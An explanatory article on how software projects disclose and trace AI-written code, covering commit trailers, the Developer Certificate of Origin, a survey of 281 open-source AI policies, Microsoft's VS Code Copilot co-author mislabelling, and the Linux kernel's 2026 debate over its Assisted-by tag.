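# Disclosing and Tracing AI Contributions to Safety-Critical Code and Policy

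## What does it mean to disclose or trace an AI contribution?

Disclosing an AI contribution means telling others that an AI system had a part in the work. Tracing one means finding out afterwards which parts the system produced, what instructions it had and who checked the result. AI systems now write a large share of new software, and officials and companies use them to draft regulations, reports and internal rules. Much of the AI-written code comes from coding agents, which edit files, run commands and submit changes with little or no human typing. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, cite an estimate for early 2026 that adoption of these agents on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, was close to 30% overall and 76% among new projects.

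Some of this work is safety-critical, meaning that its failure could cause serious harm. The older sense of the term covers software on which lives directly depend, such as the software that controls an airliner's flight, a car's brakes or a drug infusion pump. A newer sense covers the code and policy that people use to test, contain or govern AI systems. Examples are the sandbox that keeps a model under test off the internet, the script that grades its answers, and the published rules under which a developer promises to withhold a dangerous model. A fault in a brake controller can kill someone immediately, whereas a fault in a grading script can cause harm later and elsewhere by letting a dangerous model pass.

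Most of the evidence on disclosure comes from open-source software, whose developers work in public. Pump makers and AI companies mostly keep their records private.

### From prompt to merged commit

Suppose a company develops its infusion pump software publicly. The pump loses its maximum dose rate setting after a restart, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent reads the code, edits two files, writes a test and runs it. It also produces a session log of the prompts, replies, commands and changes to each file.

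That log is the fullest record of how the fix came about, and whether it survives depends on where the agent ran. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, anyone with access to the project can read the logs of the cloud version of Copilot, GitHub's agent, and users can archive those logs but not delete them. Sessions on a developer's own machine are private by default, and the developer can delete them. Claude Code, a rival agent from Anthropic, keeps local session files for 30 days by default.

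The developer now reads the agent's work, changes a constant and rewrites one condition, so the files contain work by both. Git, the program that most projects use to keep the history of their code, stores successive states of the files but not who typed what. Unless the developer saves the agent's version before editing it, the history will not show which parts each of them wrote.

Next the developer makes a commit: one recorded change to the code base, with a message and a named author. The message can end in trailers, "Key: value" lines that software can read and that Git's manual compares to e-mail headers. The message for the pump fix might look like this:

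```
pump: restore dose limit after restart

Reload the stored limit before accepting a new rate.

Co-Authored-By: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
Signed-off-by: Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>
```

The tool and its settings determine whether the AI line appears. Copilot's cloud agent lists itself as the author and the human as co-author. Claude Code lists the human as the author and itself as co-author, and users can remove the line by setting the attribution text to an empty string. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists other places where agents leave traces, including configuration files, labels and the names of branches (parallel working copies of the code). Users can switch off all the traces that *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes.

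The developer then opens a pull request, a proposed change that goes to reviewers before it joins the project. Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, read it and either merge it or send it back. Some reviewers are AI systems. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a bot that reviews patches to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

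Hora and colleagues found that projects that specify where contributors should disclose AI use most often name the pull request description. That text is stored on the hosting site, outside Git's history, so someone who copies the code years later gets the commits without it. Kernel developers send their patches by e-mail, and the covering note also stays out of the code's history. When merging, a maintainer may squash several commits into one and edit the message, and any trailer the maintainer removes never reaches the main history.

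### Disclosure, attribution, provenance and accountability

Disclosure, attribution, provenance and accountability mean different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Disclosure is a contributor's statement that AI played a part in the work, and sometimes how. Attribution names who or what produced a piece of work. Provenance is a record, which others can inspect, of where the work came from and what happened to it. Accountability is the duty of a named person or body to answer for the work, whoever or whatever wrote it.

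The pump fix could have any one of them and lack the rest:

- **Disclosure:** the developer writes "I used AI for parts of this" in the pull request. The project keeps no log, the note names no tool, and no rule settles who answers for defects.
- **Attribution:** the developer's editor inserts a line naming Copilot as co-author, and the developer never notices.
- **Provenance:** the company's build server keeps a signed record of the files it started from and the steps it ran. Nobody mentions the model that drafted the fix.
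- **Accountability:** the developer deletes every trace of the agent and answers for the change alone.

Two of these cases closely resemble real ones. In April 2026 Microsoft changed a default in its code editor, VS Code, so that the editor added a Copilot co-author line to commits. The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* reports that the line appeared even for developers who had turned the AI features off, so the attribution was sometimes false. As for accountability, the maintainers of the Python library Requests tell contributors to remove AI co-author tags and "take full ownership of every line".

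Real proposals also trade one of the four for another. Brauner's (2026) patch to the kernel's rules shortened the required trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM" (a large language model, the kind of AI system behind these tools), which kept the disclosure but dropped the tool's name. An unofficial Apache Software Foundation draft, *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, accepts a co-author line for an AI tool as a "provenance record". By the definitions above, that line is only attribution, because it names the tool but doesn't record what the tool did.

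The differences between disclosing an AI contribution, tracing it, and taking responsibility for it matter most after something has gone wrong. Naming a model in a commit trailer does not give an injured patient anyone to hold responsible. Even if the manufacturer accepts full responsibility, an investigator still needs a way to find the other functions that the same model wrote.

### The sign-off and its human signer

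Open-source projects had a tool for accountability long before coding agents existed. In the early 2000s, the SCO Group, a software company, claimed in court that its code had gone into the Linux kernel without permission. The kernel's maintainers responded with the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* contains its history and text. Torvalds, the kernel's founder, wrote in *Start documenting the sign-off procedure in SubmittingPatches* that the purpose was to better track "who did what" as patches pass through several layers of maintainers.

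A contributor makes the certification by adding a Signed-off-by trailer with a name and an e-mail address. The line certifies that at least one of three things is true:

- the contributor created the work "in whole or in part" and has the right to submit it under the project's licence;
- the work builds on earlier work whose licence, to the best of the contributor's knowledge, allows the submission;
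- the work came, unmodified, from another person who had certified it in turn.

A further clause accepts that the record is public and permanent. The certificate is a one-way statement, neither a contract nor a licence.

The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) assumes that a human certifies the contribution. If an agent wrote the pump fix, the developer can't pass it on as someone else's certified work, because the agent is not a person and has certified nothing. The developer must instead certify that they created at least part of the work, or that they know the licence of whatever it builds on, and no developer can look up what a model learned from its training data. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add the Signed-off-by trailer because only humans can legally certify the DCO. It also requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code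 and take full responsibility for it.

Those last duties are additions to the certificate, which covers the right to submit and contains no promise that the code works or that the signer has read it. The trailer is also plain text that Git adds whenever someone runs the commit command with the -s option, and an agent with command-line access can run that command too. Many projects use a bot to check that each commit has a correctly formatted sign-off, but the bot cannot identify who added it.

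### How much AI counts as AI involvement?

A yes/no label doesn't distinguish a developer who accepted one suggested line from one who never opened the file. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) dates autocompletion tools to 2021–2023, conversational assistants to 2023–2024 and agents to the years since, and all three remain in use. Several papers have proposed scales instead, often borrowing from the levels that carmakers use for self-driving. The table combines the lower steps of *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) with the upper steps of *Soei* (2026) and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026).

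| Degree of involvement | What the AI system does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Types all the code |
| Autocompletion | Predicts the next words or lines | Accepts or rejects each suggestion |
| Generated block | Writes a whole function from a description | Supervises throughout and stays responsible |
| Supervised agent | Edits files across the project | Approves each change |
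| Autonomous agent | Plans, writes, tests and submits a change | Approves the finished pull request |
| Unattended agent | Merges and deploys, and may choose its own tasks | Sets the policy, handles exceptions, audits |

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* points out that the levels describe a way of working, and one product can be used at several of them. The same agent may wait for approval of each edit in the morning and run on its own in the cloud overnight. So a commit trailer that names the tool, even with the model version, does not show the AI's degree of involvement.

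The scale measures how much an agent may do without permission, but not how much of the thinking came from the AI system. Burkov (2026), in a message to the kernel's mailing list, listed seven kinds of AI help to show how unclear the kernel's trailer was. They ranged from a model writing a patch in one go, to a model finding the bug while a human wrote the fix, to a developer learning something from the AI summary above search results. Burkov uses the trailer when a model wrote the patch, whether or not a human then checked every line, but leaves it off when a model only explored designs, debugged or reviewed, because tagging those uses would mark nearly every patch and make the distinction meaningless.

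It's FOSS (2026) reports that Microsoft's default setting, by contrast, added the Copilot trailer to any commit that involved AI at all, including a single inline completion. Counts of AI-labelled commits under these two standards would measure different things. A few projects now ask contributors to choose among three levels, roughly human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated. These levels help show how much of the text AI wrote, but not whether it contributed to the debugging or design.

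### What disclosure is for

In the thread that Burkov joined, the kernel developer Jeff Layton asked colleagues who wanted an AI trailer what they planned to do with the information. People give five main answers, and each requires a different record.

The most common purpose of disclosure is to direct review. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) identifies helping maintainers during review as the key rationale in the policies it examined. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, told Layton that the trailer was a signal for how to review a patch and that statistics were of no interest. For this purpose, a note at submission is enough, and it does no harm if the note later disappears.

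Tracing faults requires a lasting record. If the pump fix turns out to be wrong, an investigator will want the prompt, the model version and a list of everything else that model worked on. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced a trailer that permanently links each of the agent's commits to its session log, for use in review and later audits. When kernel maintainers decided in October 2026 to drop their trailer requirement, LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objected that nobody could easily tell whether a serious defect came from AI-generated code.

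Copyright risk comes from what Hora and colleagues call "recitation", where a model repeats part of its training data almost word for word. A general statement that AI helped is of little use here because it doesn't identify which lines carry the risk. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) describes a more useful record, a session log that highlights generated code matching a public project and links to the original so a developer can check its licence.

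Researchers want labels that software can count. One reason given in the kernel's documentation for its trailer was to track AI's changing role in development, and studies of AI-written code depend on whatever traces the disclosure rules produce. A careful paragraph in a pull request may help a reviewer a lot but be nearly useless for this kind of research.

Honesty towards readers is the only purpose that disclosure serves even if nobody acts on the information. The Apache draft advises contributors to document AI help so that people who later use the code understand where it came from. This reasoning applies more strongly to official documents, because someone reading a regulator's report usually has no commit history to search and no reviewer to ask. The disclosure therefore has to be in the report itself.

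## How do software projects record AI help, and what do they require?

Software projects record AI help mainly through three commit trailers (Co-authored-by, Assisted-by and Generated-by) and through notes in pull request descriptions. A developer who used Claude Code on the infusion pump fix could end the commit message with any one of these lines:

```
Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
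Assisted-by: Claude Code: claude-sonnet-4-6
Generated-by: Claude-Sonnet-4.6
```

All three name the same tool, but they make different claims about what it did.

### What each label asserts

GitHub introduced the Co-authored-by line to credit a second person who contributed meaningfully to a commit, according to the Apache Software Foundation's draft guidance on tags. Several coding agents now add the line to credit themselves. Read literally, the line makes the tool an author, which US law does not allow. The draft mentions a proposed "ai-assisted-by" tag that would avoid this problem.

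Assisted-by means only that a tool helped and the human remains the author. The contributor usually adds it, or tells the agent to. The format varies between projects. RustPython, a version of the Python language written in Rust, asks for the agent's name and the model version, as in the example above. Konstantin Ryabitsev, writing on the Linux kernel's mailing list in July 2026, suggested listing the tasks instead, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", and reported that it was easy to teach an agent to do this. A reader of that line would know that the model wrote code as well as helping with the design, but wouldn't know which model it was.

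Generated-by means that a tool produced the code. The Apache Software Foundation's *Commit messages for AI-assisted code*, another unofficial draft, recommends the label as a convention and advises contributors to explain what the AI did and what they did themselves. The draft's sample messages would be hard for software to count. One has a sentence explaining that Copilot wrote the code and a human edited it heavily, but it has no Generated-by line. The samples with the line put it above the description of the change, but Git recognises trailers only in a block at the end of the message.

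A note in the pull request has no fixed form, so developers can use a paragraph to explain which parts the model wrote and how they tested those parts, which they can't do well in a commit trailer.

| Record | What it asserts | Who usually adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authored-by | The tool shares authorship | The tool, by default |
| Assisted-by | The tool helped a human author | The contributor, or an agent on instruction |
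| Generated-by | The tool produced code in this commit | The contributor |
| Pull request note | Whatever the contributor writes | The contributor, sometimes with a line from the tool |

### What survives a squash

A common way to squash commits is Git's rebase command, which proposes a new message made by joining the old ones end to end. Suppose the agent's commit came first and the developer's correction second. If the developer accepts the proposed message, the pump fix enters the main history like this:

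```
pump: restore dose limit after restart

Reload the stored limit before accepting a new rate.

Assisted-by: Claude Code: claude-sonnet-4-6
Signed-off-by: Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>

pump: correct the limit check

Fix the constant and rewrite one condition.

Signed-off-by: Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>
```

The Assisted-by line is now in the middle of the message. A plain text search would still find it, but Git's trailer tools read only the last block, so they would return the sign-off and miss the Assisted-by line. If the two commits were in the opposite order, the AI trailer would come last and appear to cover the developer's edits too. In both cases, the main history no longer shows which change the agent made. Co-authored-by and Generated-by lines have the same problem.

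Squashing does not affect the pull request note because the note was never in the commits. Projects on GitHub can use the pull request's title and description as the squashed commit's message, which copies the note into Git's history.

Some projects ask contributors to disclose AI help in both the pull request and the commits. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, requires a declaration in the pull request and an Assisted-by trailer on each affected commit, and gives "full traceability at the commit level" as the reason. FreeCAD, a design program for engineers, also requests disclosure in both places. A project could still lose the commit-level record if it squashes its commits carelessly.

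### A survey of 281 policies

The fullest account of what projects require is the September 2026 survey by Hora and colleagues. They started with the 2,000 GitHub projects that had the most stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), leaving out copies of other projects and any project with fewer than 100 commits or none in 2026. They then looked for AI policies in three kinds of file:

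- **Dedicated policy files**, such as AI_POLICY.md: 33 projects had one.
- **Contribution guidelines:** 1,428 projects had them, 317 of these mentioned AI, and 228 turned out to contain a policy.
- **Configuration files for coding agents:** 775 projects had them, 118 of these contained the word "policy", and 34 set rules for contributors.

After removing overlaps, the researchers had policies from 245 projects. They added 36 from well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of 281.

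The three authors divided the policies among themselves and classified each on six points: AI in code, AI in communication, AI in bug and security reports, disclosure, accountability, and human involvement. To test the method, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 judgements, or 90%. The main results were:

| What the policy does | Policies | Share of 281 |
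|---|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code | 234 | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code | 42 | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 189 | 67.3% |
| Requires disclosure | 137 | 48.8% |
| Gives no guidance on disclosure | 131 | 46.6% |
| States that disclosure is not required | 13 | 4.6% |
| Makes the human contributor accountable | 122 | 43.4% |

These are shares of policies, and the search found policies for only 245 of the 2,000 popular projects, about 12%. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because the search could miss rules on a project's website or in an agent file without the word "policy". Even so, a contributor to a popular project most likely faces no written rule on AI.

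The word "requires" is also slightly too strong for some projects. The researchers cite FreeCAD as a project where disclosure must happen in two places, but its policy uses the words "we request". Their earlier study of 118 policies, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, lists Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs, among the projects that require disclosure, but Electron's text is "We encourage disclosure".

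That earlier study found that 78% of policies allowed AI, and Hora and colleagues take the rise to 83.3% as a sign that projects are not becoming more restrictive. This is weak evidence because both the sample and the categories changed. The first study counted policies that "discourage" AI, including that of Mastodon, a social network whose maintainers "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted contributions, while the second counted policies that forbid it. This stricter definition may explain some of the apparent loosening.

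The figure for accountability is perhaps surprisingly low, given how often maintainers insist on it in public. However, none of the 281 policies released contributors from responsibility, and many that did not mention accountability still required contributors to understand and test their code. Only nine policies allowed a medium or low level of human involvement.

Projects are stricter about AI use in conversation than in code. Of the 281 policies, 78 forbid AI-written comments, discussions or reviews, and 39 permit them. The DuckDB database project may hide comments that its maintainers believe an AI wrote. For bug and security reports, 44 policies permit AI and 41 forbid it. Fifteen policies forbid AI for every kind of contribution.

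#### Where and what to disclose

Hora and colleagues counted 105 mentions in policies of where to disclose AI use. The pull request description accounted for 68, commit messages for 28, issue descriptions for six, comments for two and code comments for one. Since 137 policies required disclosure and some named two places, at least 32 must have named none. For example, the search engine Meilisearch requires contributors to "transparently disclose" their tools but doesn't specify where.

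The researchers also counted 122 requirements about content. Of these, 56 were for a general description of how the contributor used AI, 40 for the agent's name, 16 for the extent of the AI's involvement and nine for the model version. The remaining one concerned the AI-generated code itself.

Disclosures like these can help reviewers, but they are poorly suited to tracing faults because at most nine of the 281 policies ask contributors to record the model version.

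#### Enforcement and revision

Many policies aim to control what developers call "AI slop", low-quality AI output that people submit in bulk. The survey found 188 countermeasures of ten types, including 91 cases of closing pull requests after little or no review, 39 of banning or blocking users, and 26 of refusing autonomous agents. Ghostty, a terminal program, adds offenders to a public list that other projects can use.

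Some projects penalize contributors for not disclosing AI use. Deno, a system for running JavaScript, doesn't penalize AI use itself, but its maintainers reject pull requests when they suspect undisclosed use. This gives honest contributors a reason to disclose, though maintainers must rely on suspicion because they can't see how a contributor worked.

To study how policies change, the researchers followed 92 dedicated policy files from the 10,000 most popular projects. Eight files dated from 2025 and 84 from 2026. Maintainers had already revised 51% of them at least once, so a contributor who learned a project's rules could be breaking them a few months later. The median length of the revised files rose from 45 to 50 lines. Of the 196 commits to these files, 31 had messages that clearly explained the change: eight tightened quality controls, seven improved disclosure rules, five enforced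 human accountability, five made the policy easier to find, three restricted AI use and three extended the policy to new activities.

### How the rules conflict

Requests, a Python library, forbids the Co-authored-by line for AI tools and makes contributors delete it, because it wants the human to own every line of the code. RustPython also forbids the line, but because it wants a more detailed label. It asks contributors to state in both the pull request and the commit messages which tool they used and how much it helped. Apache Kafka, which moves data between systems, accepts Co-Authored-By, Generated-by "or similar". A researcher who counts AI commits by searching for Co-authored-by would therefore find some in Kafka but none in Requests or RustPython if all their contributors followed the rules, however much AI they used.

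Some policies ask for the degree of involvement. PicoClaw, an AI assistant that its developers built largely with AI, requires every pull request to carry one of three levels:

- **Fully AI-generated:** AI wrote the code, and the contributor reviewed and validated it.
- **Mostly AI-generated:** AI wrote a draft, and the contributor made significant changes.
- **Mostly human-written:** the contributor led, and AI gave suggestions or nothing at all.

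Kornia, a computer-vision library, also has three levels but divides them differently. Its lowest level means no AI at all, which PicoClaw has no label for, and its highest covers any change where an agent produced most of the code. Code that an agent drafted and a human then heavily revised could be "mostly AI-generated" at PicoClaw and either "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated" at Kornia. Kornia's maintainers acknowledge that the line between those two labels is fuzzy and promise not to punish anyone for choosing wrongly. That seems sensible, since a contributor who fears a penalty will tend to pick the lower level.

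The code base of SHAP, a library for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, includes instructions for Claude to track its own contributions as autonomous, assisted or advised. This saves the contributor work, and Claude has access to the session when it chooses a level. But the record depends on Claude's judgement of its own role, and Claude can't see edits the developer makes after the session ends.

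Other projects require disclosure only above a threshold. Actual Budget, a personal finance program, asks for a short note when AI generated a "significant portion" of the work. Godot, a game engine, defines substantial code more precisely, based on the amount, the complexity, the contributor's experience and the risk of merging, and presumes that changes of under 15 lines are trivial. Line counts are a poor guide for safety-critical code. The pump fix might well be under 15 lines, and one wrong constant in it could cause an overdose. Godot's definition could still cover such a fix because it includes risk, but a contributor in a hurry may check only the line count.

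Some maintainers see no need for disclosure. The ClickHouse database project treats AI as a normal tool, like an editor or a keyboard. The developers of Goose, itself a coding agent, tell contributors that it would be odd if they had not used AI. Python's developers appreciate a note in the pull request but do not require one. Some developers also object that trailers naming a product amount to free advertising. The Linux kernel's maintainers used this argument when they stopped asking for model names.

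### Projects that ban AI-written code

Projects' reasons for banning AI help vary more than the bans themselves. The maintainers of Immich, a photo manager, ask people not to open model-generated pull requests because such code needs "a large amount of back-and-forth". Mastodon's maintainers attributed their reluctance to the importance of genuine human interaction. The developer of Copyparty, a file server, advertises the program as "100% organic, free-range, human-written software".

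The bans also cover different things. The Zig programming language project excludes all model-generated code and prose. The project behind the video downloader yt-dlp forbids using AI tools for any kind of contribution, which would include asking a model to find a bug that a human then fixes. NLnet Labs, which makes software for the internet's naming and routing systems, requires a human author for all code and documentation.

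Immich's reason is about reviewers' time, so better models could remove it, whereas Mastodon's would hold even if every AI patch were perfect. Any ban discourages contributors from disclosing AI use, because admitting it gets their contribution rejected. Maintainers of a project with a ban therefore can't treat a lack of AI labels as proof that its code was written without AI.

### What the tools write by default

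Contributors often don't write these labels themselves. Under the default settings in Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*, the agent ends each commit message with a line reading "Generated with Claude Code" and a trailer such as:

```
Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 4.6 <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

Claude Code also puts the "Generated with" line in pull request descriptions. The default trailer includes the model version, which very few projects request in their policies. But someone who uses it with the default settings on RustPython will break the project's rule with the first commit.

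Users can replace or remove each text separately. One of Anthropic's examples changes the trailer to "Co-Authored-By: AI", which still discloses AI use but omits the tool's name. The same setting could insert an Assisted-by line in a project's preferred format. A guide by VelvetShark describes a newer switch, `"attribution": false`, which turns off all the labels at once, and tells readers their commits will be "100% yours again". The switch also removes the link to the agent's session that Claude Code adds to work from its cloud and remote-control sessions. That link would help an investigator far more than a name would.

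Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.281 reject the newer switch and ignore the entire settings file that contains it, according to VelvetShark. That file can also hold rules about which files the agent may not read and which commands it may not run, so a developer who tries to hide a trailer with the switch on an old version could remove those restrictions too.

Enforcing a label depends on who controls the settings. Anthropic lets an organisation deploy managed settings that employees' own files cannot override, so a pump manufacturer could require or forbid the trailer on every developer's machine. The maintainers of an open-source project can include a settings file in the code base, but each contributor can override it with a private one. In both cases, a developer can still edit the commit message by hand before sharing the work.

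Other agents work in similar ways. Crush adds a co-author trailer and a "Generated with Crush" line unless the user turns them off (*feat: add attribution settings to config and bash tool*). OpenAI's Codex has a setting for the attribution text, and *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026) shows how a team can keep the label for automated work and leave it blank for exploratory work. As of March 2026, companies could not lock that setting, so individual engineers could override it.

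### The VS Code dispute

The Copilot label in VS Code, Microsoft's editor, shows what can go wrong when a default changes. Microsoft introduced the setting that controls the label, `git.addAICoAuthor`, in March 2026. The release notes, Microsoft's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), list three values. "Off", the default at the time, adds nothing. "chatAndAgent" adds a Co-authored-by trailer for code from Copilot's chat or agent mode, and "all" extends this to inline completions. The trailer appears only on commits made inside VS Code, so a developer who accepts Copilot's code and then commits from the command line gets no label, whatever the setting.

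Accounts differ on which value Microsoft chose when it turned the setting on in April. heise online's *WTF* reports that a test of version 1.118 on a Mac found "chatAndAgent". It's FOSS reported that even a single completion produced a trailer, which matches "all". The default may have changed between versions.

There is good evidence that the editor also credited Copilot with purely human work. It's FOSS reports that the fix set the setting back to "off" and corrected a detection fault that had added the trailer when Copilot was not in use. It also reports that the developer who approved the change apologised for turning the setting on without enough scrutiny. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* identifies the developer as Dmitriy Vasyura and quotes Vasyura as saying that some customers expect the feature and that many similar tools have it. Microsoft's release notes for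 the next version, *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026), mention neither the setting nor the fault.

A false label can harm the developer whose commit carries it. In a comment quoted by Windows Central, one user said the trailer could make it look as if they used an AI tool their company had not approved. A false label can also be awkward to remove. Developers on a project hosted by 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile phone networks, found the Copilot line in one of their commits and opened an issue, *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, to replace the message. Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents, including the message and the previous commit's identifier, so correcting an old message changes the identifier of that commit and of every commit built on it. A safety team that had listed those identifiers in its test reports would have to update the reports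 or leave the false label in place.

The VS Code fault made AI's share of the code look too large, whereas the usual error, missing labels, makes it look too small. A Copilot trailer from the affected versions is weak evidence that Copilot wrote anything in that commit.

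## Why did the Linux kernel adopt an AI tag and then turn against it?

The Linux kernel's developers adopted a disclosure rule for AI-assisted code in February 2026 and agreed to drop it eight months later. The rule asked contributors to add a tag (a commit trailer) naming the AI tool they had used. Supporters wanted to use the tag to trace problems later and to decide how to review a patch. But many contributors ignored the rule, and the tag didn't show how they had used the AI, which was what reviewers most wanted to know.

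The Linux kernel's AI tag is the best-documented test of a disclosure rule in critical infrastructure. Linux runs most of the world's servers and every Android phone, and its developers argue about their rules on public mailing lists.

### The undisclosed patch

In June 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin told a conference that an AI model had written an entire patch, including the commit message, that went into Linux 6.15 under Levin's name. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports that Levin reviewed and tested the patch but did not write the code. The change was small. The new code had to give the size of a lookup table as an exponent of 2 instead of a number of entries, so the model replaced 128 with 7. It also removed a later step that was no longer needed.

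The problem was that other developers hadn't known where the patch came from. Nobody seems to have found a fault in the patch itself. Corbet (2025) writes in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* that the news surprised several of them, including the maintainer who had accepted the patch. Levin had broken no rule, because the kernel had none about AI. One reader of LWN, the Linux news site that published both articles, was baffled that Levin had not disclosed the model's role. Another replied that nobody discloses which editor they use, an argument that Torvalds would make much more forcefully in October 2026.

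David Alan Gilbert then suggested a Generated-by tag for any tool that produces a patch, including Coccinelle, a program that kernel developers have long used to make the same edit in many places. Levin suggested the existing Co-developed-by tag. The kernel normally requires a sign-off from every co-developer, so this needed an exception for AI models. David Hildenbrand thought a new tag, such as Assisted-by, would be more appropriate.

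Other developers wanted no tag at all. Konstantin Ryabitsev argued that information about AI use belonged in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, said this information mattered only during review and that putting it in the permanent history was "just free advertising".

They lost in 2025, mainly because other developers wanted to be able to trace AI contributions. Kees Cook at first agreed with them, but came to think tags would be useful if developers ever had to find every patch that a particular tool had made. Steven Rostedt wanted to look for patterns in the bugs that a tool introduced, and Laurent Pinchart wanted a way to track down copyright problems. Few expected a ban on AI to work. Mark Brown thought contributors would use AI without disclosing it whatever the rules were, and saw this as a reason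 to encourage openness.

### The rule in Linux 7.0

Torvalds never wanted a special rule for AI. Zack Brown (2027), in *Zack's Kernel News*, quotes a November 2025 message in which Torvalds called AI "just another tool" and said the documentation should cover tools in general. The Maintainers Summit, a yearly meeting of about 30 senior developers, discussed the question in Tokyo that December. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) lists the outcomes: humans must take responsibility for patches, purely machine-generated submissions are unwelcome, and contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to document these points but did not promise to enforce them.

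Torvalds merged the resulting document on 10 February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*, and it shipped with Linux 7.0. It set this format for the tag, followed here by the document's own example:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The optional tools at the end were specialised programs for analysing code, and contributors were not to list basic tools such as compilers and editors. The kernel documentation says agents "MUST NOT" add a Signed-off-by tag, but only that contributions "should" include an Assisted-by tag.

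Levin's *[PATCH v2] docs* also included a notice requiring any AI coding assistant to read and follow the new document before contributing. This was sensible because an agent that writes the commit message can add the tag even if the developer has never heard of it.

A month after the merge, the script that kernel developers run to catch formatting mistakes still did not recognise the tag, and Levin (2026), in *[PATCH v2] checkpatch*, had to add support for it. In the same week, Theodore Ts'o asked whether the tag was needed on a patch he had written to fix problems that an AI review bot had found in a commit. The rule did not clearly cover this case, because the code contained no AI output but the commit message quoted the bot's concerns.

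Torvalds had also doubted that any document would stop bad AI patches. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that he said in January 2026 that the people who send such patches do not label them.

### The argument of July 2026

On 1 July Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, asked why the kernel needed to know which assistant a contributor had used. Brauner complained that the Git history had become free advertising for AI companies, and that most people outside the core group of developers weren't disclosing AI use anyway. Brauner preferred to drop the requirement completely, but offered to compromise on a tag reading only "Assisted-by: LLM".

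Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and writes for LWN, answered from memory with two reasons for the detail. If a court ruled against a particular model on copyright, or a model turned out to be prone to one type of security flaw, developers could find the commits that might be affected. He would not guess whether the detail would ever prove useful in either case, and thought the kernel should enforce the rule seriously or drop it.

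Both of Corbet's reasons depend on people recording the model's name in the permanent history, and only about 5% of recent commits had the tag at the time. If a model's code often failed to release memory, an investigator could still start with its tagged commits. But checking them all would not show that the rest of the kernel was free of that model's mistakes.

The next day Jeff Layton proposed removing the requirement. He argued that not everyone followed it, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that maintainers should get people to follow the rule, and that contributors could make up a model name if advertising was a concern, since the tag mattered only as a signal for review. Pinchart used the information to decide how to review a patch and what priority to give it. For this, the information had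 to be readable when the patch arrived, but it did not have to be in a tag.

Layton then suggested that contributors explain their AI use in the cover letter, which would allow more detail without cluttering the commit history. Lorenzo Stoakes disagreed, because reviewers can immediately spot or search for a standard tag but have to read through "vague paragraphs". Stoakes also asked whether a rule was worthless just because some people broke it, as happens with every kernel rule.

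Stoakes was right that imperfect compliance doesn't make a rule useless, but Kicinski raised a harder objection, that the patches most in need of the tag tended not to have it. These came from inexperienced developers who simply trust the model's output, and Kicinski said they left the tag off because they were ashamed or wanted full credit. If so, a maintainer who gave tagged patches extra scrutiny would be spending that time on the more careful contributors. Kicinski was speaking from experience as a maintainer and gave no figures, but the claim matches Torvalds's prediction in January.

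Besides complaining, Kicinski ran a local script that automatically stripped the AI tags from commit messages, to keep the history of the networking code free of advertisements. As a result, some contributors followed the rule, but the commit history kept no record of their AI use.

Vlastimil Babka thought that enforcement was impossible, because a contributor confronted about an obviously AI-written patch could deny it and the maintainer would have no definite proof. He suspected that this had already happened in the memory-management code. Contributors who disclosed their AI use would also face more scrutiny than those who lied, so people would stop disclosing. Pinchart answered that hiding AI use was risky too, because kernel development runs on trust and maintainers demand more from people who deceive them. That risk deters someone who plans to contribute for years much more than a stranger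 sending a single patch.

Hildenbrand, who had suggested the tag's name, now found it of little use because it didn't show how a contributor had used AI, and a contributor who left it out might still have used AI. Several people wanted to add a comment to the tag explaining how AI was used, and one developer offered the example "Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases". Hildenbrand drafted a patch along these lines on 7 July.

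The kernel adopted only Brauner's shorter tag. Ts'o had supplied another argument for it, which was that some developers use unreleased models whose names are not public. The new example in the documentation was:

```
Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse
```

Contributors could now name the free tools that had checked a patch but not the model that had written it. This satisfied people who disliked the advertising, and reviewers could still see that a patch involved AI. But both of Corbet's reasons required the model's name. Layton had said on the first day that if the kernel was going to weaken the tag, it should drop the requirement altogether.

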